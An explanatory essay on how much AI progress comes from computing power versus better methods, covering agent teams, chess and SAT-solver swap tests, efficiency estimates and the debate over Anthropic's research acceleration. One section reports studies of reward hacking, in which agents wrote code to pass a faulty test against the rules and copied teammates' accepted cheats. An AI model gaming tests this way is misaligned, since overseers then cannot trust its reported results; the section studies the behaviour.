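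On financial analysis, teams of agents with a leader scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent, a relative improvement of 80.8%. This work is easy to divide: one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The leader then combines what they found.

On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 57% and teams scored between 17% and 35%. To build a wall, an agent has to look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft the wall, in that order. One team assigned the recipe to one agent, the list of materials to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used computing that the team needed for thinking.

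The differences on most other tests were smaller. The best teams did 9% better than a single agent at finding information on the web and 6% better at office tasks, but every kind of team did slightly worse at repairing software. Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse on average. They tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because the losses from coordination were then larger than the remaining room for improvement.

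The equal budget makes this a fair test of teamwork but a poor test of a large cluster. A company that owns 100,000 chips can give each of the four agents a full budget instead of dividing one budget among them, and the comparison then depends on how long anyone is willing to wait. A larger budget would still not help much with the wall, because its steps have to happen in order, like the serial part of a job under Amdahl's law.

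Larger teams also put more work into coordination. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications together, and the amount of text per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and kept rising in larger teams. The best size presumably depends on the task, as OpenAI's much larger group shows. Text per agent also doesn't measure the quality of the finished program.

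### Mistakes that spread between agents

Agents in a team benefit from seeing one another's work, but they can also copy bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure this. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

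Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

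Agents plausibly copied cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance when they explained what they had done. A cheat also shows how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, which would explain why agents copied even rejected ones. Changing only the label from "rejected" to "accepted" greatly increased copying, so permission clearly matters, though both reasons probably play a part.

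Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents gave warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit did not always last.

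The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with a faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. But The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which agents found fraudulent proofs in a shared library of accepted ones.

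Agreement among a cluster's agents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A thousand agents that have read the same record may give the same wrong answer because one of them gave it first.

### Why twice as many copies do not do twice the research

Copies of a model can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate, because they have the same weights and learned from the same text. Different models also share many weaknesses. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same mathematics problems. In another test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the problems where the first keeps failing.

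Another difficulty in research is that finding something twice is hardly better than finding it once. Suppose in a year a team of agents can find 60 of the 100 discoveries within its reach. A second, independent team with the same success rate would also find 60, but about 36 of them would be the same, so together the teams would find about 84. If the second team tends to think of the same things as the first, the total would be closer to 60.

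In a 1995 model of economic growth, Charles Jones let research output depend on the number of researchers raised to a power of at most one, to allow for duplicated work. With a power of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 41%, and doubling output takes four times as many researchers. Nobody has measured this power for copies of an AI, and it surely differs between fields.

Managers can reduce the duplication by giving agents different work. OpenAI gave its groups different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and only later shared the best findings among them. Waiting to share keeps one group's early mistake from misleading everyone, but a group may spend days on something that another has already ruled out.

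Some research also has to wait for experiments. A thousand copies can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but a trial of each one still takes months. In AI research, the experiments run on the same kind of chips as the copies. If a laboratory with a fixed number of chips doubles its copies, it has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

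## Old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones

Many old programs and computers still work, so people can run old programs on modern computers and modern programs on old ones to see whether a better program or a faster computer helps more.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes for such a test with chess programs. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) separates three causes of progress: better programs, bigger computers, and programs better suited to bigger computers. On the old computer, a modern program benefits only from improvements that would have helped at the time. On the new computer, it also benefits from methods that need high speed, so its lead over the old program should be larger.

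### Deep Blue and Stockfish

A chess program, or engine, looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions it reaches. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it ran on a supercomputer with 30 linked machines and 480 chips made only for chess, and examined about 200 million positions per second. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* estimates that an eight-core home computer two decades later still examined positions about ten times more slowly. Yet in 2009 an engine on a mobile phone reached grandmaster level, because programs had improved so much.

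Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how far a better program could have replaced Deep Blue's hardware. The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines that did not use a neural network. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine, had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older engines, and used old benchmarks to match each limit to the speed of real computers. Stockfish had an Elo rating of about 3,400 on 2020 hardware, about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home computer, and 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz 486 chip, available in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS.

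Hippke repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and moved the date for matching Kasparov to 1997. With the engines of their own day, home computers reached that level only around 2006. The processor speeds in the same post suggest a date earlier than 1997. Stockfish needs about 80,000 positions per move to reach Kasparov's rating, or 3,600 per second at Hippke's time limit, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 per second. Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so the comparison with Kasparov is approximate. Even so, a home computer running Stockfish could probably have replaced Deep Blue in 1997.

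This is a clear case of a hardware overhang. Hippke puts its size in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The overhang shrinks on very slow computers, however, as these figures from the 2021 post show. Each row has a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above:

| Positions per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
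| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Extra speed therefore matters most when computers are weak, which supports the view that hardware limited AI in its early decades. At 1 MIPS, the speed of a VAX, Stockfish would examine little more than a thousand positions per move and play at a rating below 1,900, the level of a good club player. To match Kasparov, it would need over three hours per move instead of three minutes, and far more memory than a VAX had. These chess results do not support McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough.

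But Stockfish's programmers do not write for such slow machines. Czub points out in *The future of computer chess*, a discussion among chess enthusiasts, that Ed Schröder raised the rating of his engines from 1734 to 1950 on the same 5 MHz chip. An engine designed for a slow computer may well play better on it than a modern engine would.

### Rebel 6 on a modern computer

The opposite test runs an old engine on a modern computer. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) uses Rebel 6, another of Schröder's engines, which had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. In the first overnight run, Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This showed that Rebel was weaker, but not by how much, because estimating the gap requires at least a few draws.

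Hippke then rented a large server for a longer match against Stockfish 13. Rebel won none of the 1,911 games and drew 18, which implies a rating gap of about 941 points, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 at that speed, so Rebel's rating was about 2,689. Roughly 200 times as much computing power had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. Rebel on the old Pentium was 1,215 points below Stockfish on the modern computer, so faster hardware closed 23% of the gap and the better program accounted for the rest.

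Hippke also found that Stockfish 13 examining 20,000 positions per move was about as strong as Rebel examining 16 million. Rebel could examine about 90,000 on the old Pentium. Stockfish spends longer on each position, but Stockfish on the old computer would probably still beat Rebel on the new one.

Stockfish 8 loses about 400 points at the speed of a 1997 computer but is still several hundred points ahead of Rebel. Some chess programmers had expected hardware to account for most of the gain. A contributor to the online discussion *Hardware vs Software* thought this was beyond argument, because modern engines would be hundreds of points weaker on old machines.

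The share of progress due to hardware depends on the period. Between 2013 and 2021, good home computers became about eight times as fast for chess. In Hippke's tests, this speedup closed half of the 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Over longer periods, hardware's share falls because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last.

Whether hardware or programs mattered more also depends on the level of play. Christiano calculated from Hippke's data that a modern engine could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, the old engine could have won for less than a thousandth of the original cost. By that measure, hardware had improved more than programs. Better programs matter more for matching the engines of 2015, because the old ones cannot reach that level on any realistic computer.

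### Logic solvers from two decades

A logic solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them. This problem is called satisfiability, or SAT. Each added variable doubles the number of possible combinations, so there are soon too many to try, and solvers need ways to rule out many at once.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 467 MHz computer from 1999 and on a computer from 2019, and allowed 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average, the solvers completed this many:

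| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. But both teams solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of a team's three solvers completed. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware in this field.

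New hardware alone adds 27 solved problems and new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138. About half of the gain therefore requires both, and it makes little sense to credit that half to either one. A different set of problems could change the proportions.

MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the slightly older Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's programmers had tuned it for modern hardware. They also tested the computer scientist Donald Knuth's version of a search method from 1962. It solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of faster hardware did not help it. With an added step that simplifies each problem before the search, it solved 4 on the old computer and 45 on the new one, so someone who tried that step in 1999 could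 reasonably have concluded that it was useless.

### A network from 1989

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a similar exchange with a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. According to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), course material based on Karpathy's experiment, the network was historically important because it learned all its numbers by backpropagation and did a practical job. People had set some of the numbers in earlier networks by hand.

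The 1989 network had 9,760 internal numbers. Training it on 7,291 small pictures of digits took three days on a workstation, but only about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The accuracy hardly changed. Karpathy's version misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% in 1989. The difference may be due to the pictures, because the originals seem to be lost and Karpathy had to use substitutes.

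He then kept the network about the same size and added later methods. He changed how the program measured errors and adjusted its numbers, trained it on slightly shifted copies of the pictures, and switched off random parts of the network during training. Mistakes fell from 82 to 32 out of 2,007. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant about 12 days in 1989. These methods could therefore have improved the network on the computers of the time, which is some of the best evidence that a lack of ideas limited AI progress.

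However, the gains from new methods ran out quickly. Training longer on seven times as many pictures reduced the mistakes to 54 with the original methods and to 24 with the new ones. The run with the original methods required about 30 times as much training as the 1989 run, which would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. Many other later inventions help only in much larger networks. Karpathy concluded that if he were sent back to 1989, he would eventually need a bigger computer.

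In 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton used a similar network, with more computing power, to win an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15%, while the other teams had about 25%. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes an email in which LeCun says that the winners used "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credits a very efficient program for graphics chips, which let them train the network in about a week on one machine and try many variations. LeCun had an interest in crediting his own method, and the team also had far more pictures than he had in 1989. Still, this was largely an old program on new hardware, and it did much better than programs that experts had designed more recently.

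### Language models on old machines

Hobbyists have also run small language models on old computers. Yeo (2025) adapted a program by Karpathy to run on MS-DOS, an operating system of the 1980s and 1990s. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* used a Pentium II bought for £118.88. SupraLabs reports that a user ran one of its models on a 1999 Athlon computer.

| Computer | Internal numbers in the model | Pieces of text per second | Figures from |
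|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz (1990s) | 260,000 | 2.1 | Yeo |
| Pentium laptop, 200 MHz (1996) | 15 million | 0.43 | Yeo |
| Pentium II (late 1990s) | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | EXO Labs |
| Athlon, 1 GHz (1999) | 50 million | 1.3 | SupraLabs |
| Pentium M laptop, 1.7 GHz (2004) | 110 million | 1.7 | Yeo |

The billion-number model would need about 15 hours to write a page of 500 pieces. It does not fit in the Pentium II's memory, so the computer would have to keep reading parts of it from disk. The smaller models are more practical but much less capable. Yeo's models write simple children's stories. The user with the Athlon found the output of the model they ran "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

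The old computers only ran these models, which had been trained on modern chips. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories that Yeo's models learned from. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which a programmer named Damien trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a small 1970s computer. According to daily.dev, the network has 1,216 internal numbers and learns to reverse a row of eight digits. It could do this perfectly after 350 training steps, which took about five minutes.

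One of Damien's compromises was the training method. *ATTN/11*, the project's page, explains that Adam, a common modern method, would have tripled the memory needed for the network's numbers. He used a simpler method to fit everything in 32 kilobytes. Yeo's model with 15 million numbers needs about 60 megabytes, around 1,800 times as much.

A transformer could therefore have learned a task in the 1970s, but only one that a beginner could program in a few lines. A researcher who thought of the design at the time would have had little reason to pursue it.

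### The computing behind a modern program

A modern program keeps some of the benefits of modern computing even when it runs on an old machine. Stockfish's programmers test each change by playing thousands of quick games. At a minute per game, 5,000 games take one core of a modern processor about three and a half days. The 75 MHz Pentium is about 240 times slower and would need more than two years. Modern engines contain a great many small improvements, and a programmer in 1995 who tested with fewer or shallower games would have missed many of them.

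The chess experiments therefore show that a 1990s home computer could have run Stockfish, but not that anyone could have written it at the time. This weakens their support for the ideas view and fits Legg's argument that faster computers make good programs easier to find. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge in a modern engine that took more computing to discover than the old programmers had available. Hippke could leave out tables of solved endgames, but nobody can remove what Stockfish's programmers learned from their test games.

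Neural networks lose more on slow machines than conventional programs do. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, needed only about half the computing power to match it. A larger network might not fit in an old computer's memory.

Go is a more extreme case. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that KataGo, a Go program with a neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search. Older programs cannot reach that level even on large clusters. The commenter gives most of the credit to hardware, because the search methods are old and the networks need training that old computers could not have done. This leaves out the work of finding a way to train such networks, but it shows that a swap test can mislead, because KataGo takes little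 computing to run and used most of its computing in training.

*The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025) quotes a stricter rule that Czub suggested in October 2025. He thinks an improvement that does not fit into the 64 kilobytes of an old chess computer may be progress in hardware rather than software. This goes too far, because somebody has to invent a method that uses extra memory well. Rebel had 128 megabytes in its match with Stockfish and still could not win a game.

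### Why hardware and algorithms improved together

Grace compared progress in six areas: logic solvers, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess engines, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, with roughly half the gain coming from hardware. For one kind of planning problem, algorithms had become 3,300 times as fast and hardware 1,600 times as fast.

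Most of these figures come from contests and published records, not from running old programs on new computers or new programs on old ones. Grace warns that people tend to report on algorithms that improved quickly, and that progress is faster where it is easy to measure. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her overall estimate "with low confidence" and does not update it for developments since 2013.

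Robin Hanson saw Grace's results before she published them and thought the similar rates needed an explanation. Huge companies develop chips, while many small groups develop algorithms, so there is no obvious reason for the two to improve at the same pace. He suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2013 that progress in hardware drives progress in algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers cannot explore most of them until computers are fast enough. He later added that people may already know better algorithms that are not worth using on small machines, as with Knuth's simplifying step.

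Hanson predicted that algorithms that run on one processor would improve more slowly, because single processors were no longer getting faster as quickly as before. Results from Fichte and colleagues allow a rough check of this. On their 2019 computer, the best solver they tested from 2003 completed 93 of the 200 problems, one from 2008 completed 178, and the best from 2019 completed 195. Progress slowed after 2008, but this was almost unavoidable because only 22 problems were left.

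If Hanson is right, swap tests understate hardware's contribution, because faster computers helped people find or adopt the better programs. But his explanation does not cover every case. Karpathy's improvements needed at most 12 days of training on a 1989 workstation, so a laboratory with one workstation could have tested about thirty variations in a year. Computers were already fast enough to show that those ideas worked, but researchers took many more years to find or adopt most of them.

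## How much of recent AI progress comes from computing power

Researchers can measure how much chess software has improved by running a modern engine on an old computer, but they can't train a 2026 language model on 2012 chips. They instead estimate how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same result. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

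### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It knows how performance rose with compute under its 2025 methods, and estimates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The new methods therefore needed 3.3 times less compute, and

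3 (physical compute) × 3.3 (efficiency) = 10 (effective compute)

Because the factors multiply, a fair way to divide the credit is to compare them in powers of ten. By that measure, extra compute supplied 48% of the gain and better methods 52%. The weak point is the figure of 10²⁶, which the company had to extrapolate because it never trained so large a model with its old methods.

### Three estimates

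Anson Ho and colleagues, who published the best-known estimate in 2024, found that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods had. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which methods could improve each year. They estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed to predict text equally well about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

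A later estimate uses tests of ability instead of text prediction. Any one test is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale with the formula

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply scores rise on that test. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 1.60 and an *α* of 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%. Ho and Denain's team fitted the capabilities, difficulties and *α* values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models.

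The best models' capability scores rose by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI combined these scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the gain came from compute and how much from other sources. Each year, reaching a given capability took about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. For each performance level on an index of ten tests, it tracks the least compute used to reach that level by models from 2023 to 2025. This minimum fell 16-fold a year under one way of averaging the levels and nearly 60-fold under another.

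These estimates differ partly because the 2024 one is based on models' loss and the other two on test scores. The later stage of training improved a great deal after 2023, and test scores reflect that improvement much more than loss does.

Catching up is also easier than leading. A company that is catching up knows from the start that the goal is possible, and it can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The compute counted for the small model leaves out what somebody else used to train the large one. A 60-fold saving for followers is therefore compatible with much slower progress among the leaders.

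The 60-fold figure has drawn fair criticism. The yearly savings ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold across levels, and the estimates for some levels relied on two models released within weeks of each other. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests or trained them on leaked questions. The figure also counts only training compute, so it leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models need each time someone uses them.

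One critic suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Without them, the higher figure fell from 57 to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, but thought threefold was too low for catching up. When asked for a prediction, the critic expected the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model to fall about 13-fold in a year. The MIRI analysis predicts a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. Followers therefore seem likely to save well over threefold on compute, but the size of the saving is very uncertain.

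### Gains that grow with compute

The threefold estimate assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this with ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one innovation at a time from a modern network, retrained it, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

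In small networks, the savings totaled less than tenfold. Innovations that other researchers had measured added less than another tenfold, which left most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain since 2012 unexplained.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers replaced them. The transformers' loss fell faster than the LSTMs' as compute grew, so their advantage widened with scale. By extending this trend to the largest models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

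A small difference in the rate of improvement can produce a very large saving. Suppose an old and a new kind of network perform equally well with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Beyond that point, loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.04 for the old kind and *C*^−0.05 for the new kind, where *C* is compute. These exponents are invented, though the second resembles the one in the 2020 scaling law. If the new network uses *m* times the starting compute, the old one needs *m*^1.25 times as much to match it:

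| Compute for the new network | Compute for the old network to match it | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | None |
| 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 100-fold |

A researcher limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would see no reason to adopt the idea. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the same idea saves 99% of the compute. This hundredfold saving requires both the idea and the large computer, so it can't be attributed entirely to either. In the tests of old and new logic solvers, about half of the improvement likewise required both new programs and new hardware.

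Transformers also suit clusters better than LSTMs. During training, a transformer can process every piece of a text at the same time, while an LSTM has to process the pieces in order. A comparison in FLOP misses this advantage because it counts operations and leaves out the time chips spend waiting. The transformer is a good example of what Sutton meant by a method that makes use of computation.

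### Byrnes's reading

Byrnes, who expects a future AI to need only a gaming graphics card, draws a stronger conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, the usual calculation would show tenfold algorithmic progress over those seven years, even with no change to the algorithm.

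He guesses that changes to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the switch to transformers or DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text. He puts other improvements in separate groups: handling longer texts, making better use of particular chips, providing better training data, and adding new abilities, such as reasoning, that an efficiency figure cannot express.

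He also suspects that some company estimates count the same progress twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts the useful share of their rated speed from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, they might reasonably record a 1.5-fold improvement in method. But multiplying that figure by the growth in the number of chips would overstate the total, because the share has only returned to its original level. These gains are also limited, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

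As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with Karpathy's nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. He suggests this division of the 600-fold fall in price:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

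Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes chose the four factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they are not measurements, and he says he has no experience training language models. GPT-2 was a small model that already used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers and any improvement that helps only large models. This may be why the rate is lower than Ho and colleagues' threefold a year.

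Byrnes's argument is more convincing as a warning against treating a yearly saving as a measure of how fast people have ideas than as a description of progress in general. His figure of 30% a year excludes reasoning and better data, both of which a company forecasting its next model would want to include.

### Davidson's correction

Davidson considers what scale-dependent methods mean for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more hardware. Forecasters often estimate the chance of this using *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement helps produce the next one quickly enough, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Past growth in compute may have raised measured efficiency, making *r* look too high.

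In his example, the 2026 methods reduced the compute needed 3.3-fold when the company used them with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To remove the effect of the larger amount of compute, the company would try the 2026 methods with the earlier 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the reduction at constant compute is only 2.5-fold.

Davidson considers this a small correction, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and compute does not grow much in that time. He says the saving would be inflated far more if a company discovered a method and judged it only after its training runs had grown a thousandfold. His reasoning is sound, but it depends on a guess about what companies measure, and he asks them to publish the data.

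Even the small correction, from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, could move *r* across the threshold. It lowers the growth rate, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9.

### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published some of the best evidence for the importance of methods. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that led the field, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

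The limit of 10²⁶ operations is surprisingly low, since Colossus 2 could perform that many in about a day at 40% of its rated speed. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a Claude model just under the limit used at most about five times as much. If methods improved sixfold a year for three years, they multiplied effective compute by 216. Additional computing power would then account for less than a quarter of the total growth in effective compute, measured in powers of ten. This comparison is rough because it uses models from two companies and assumes that the sixfold rate holds.

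Kaplan's figures for individual models also support this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, so these gains did not come from ideas alone.

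"Most" also doesn't mean all, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies may need more compute for the same result. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

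Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company needs compute to find better methods as well as to train the models that use them.

### Compute for experiments

Before a company trains a new model, it tests possible improvements on smaller ones. If each test takes 1% of the compute of the final run, a hundred tests use as much compute as the run itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its research compute in the previous year on experiments and other work rather than on the final training of models it released. Outsiders who look only at the size of a training run therefore miss much of the compute behind a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly lists how companies divide their compute as one of three measurements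 for following progress inside AI companies.

The distinction matters in a dispute over Anthropic's own research. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

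METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with research, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

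Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the company's unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration a much more likely explanation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but divides the credit differently. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which leaves open how much compute Anthropic gave to experiments. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

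progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI makes the staff *K* times as productive. They can now write code for *K* times as many experiments, so the company has good reason to give them *K* times as much compute to run them. Progress then speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which is simply *K*. AI supplies 55% of that gain and compute 45%. Applied to the 80% that METR attributed to AI, this gives:

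| Source | Share of the speed-up | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's work | 44% | 1.33 |
| More compute for experiments | 36% | 1.26 |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.14 |
| All together | 100% | 1.9 |

Tadepalli does not know how much compute Anthropic added, and he infers the amount from what a sensible company would do. Chips are scarce, and those that run experiments cannot also serve customers. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of his post, reports that he concedes AI's share could reach 80% if every doubling of compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive. The company would then respond to a doubling of productivity by adding only about a quarter more compute.

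Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the whole gain. But anyone who wants to know what would happen without the extra chips needs Tadepalli's division. The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, provided the cause is plausibly AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

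The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause, large-scale training in reasoning, which perhaps benefited Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI likewise finds that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and AI was not yet good enough then to do much of the research.

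The timing fits, and METR too thought that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025. But METR also had interviews and internal data, which may distinguish the two explanations better than the index can. A second acceleration at Anthropic would be hard to explain by the late arrival of reasoning.

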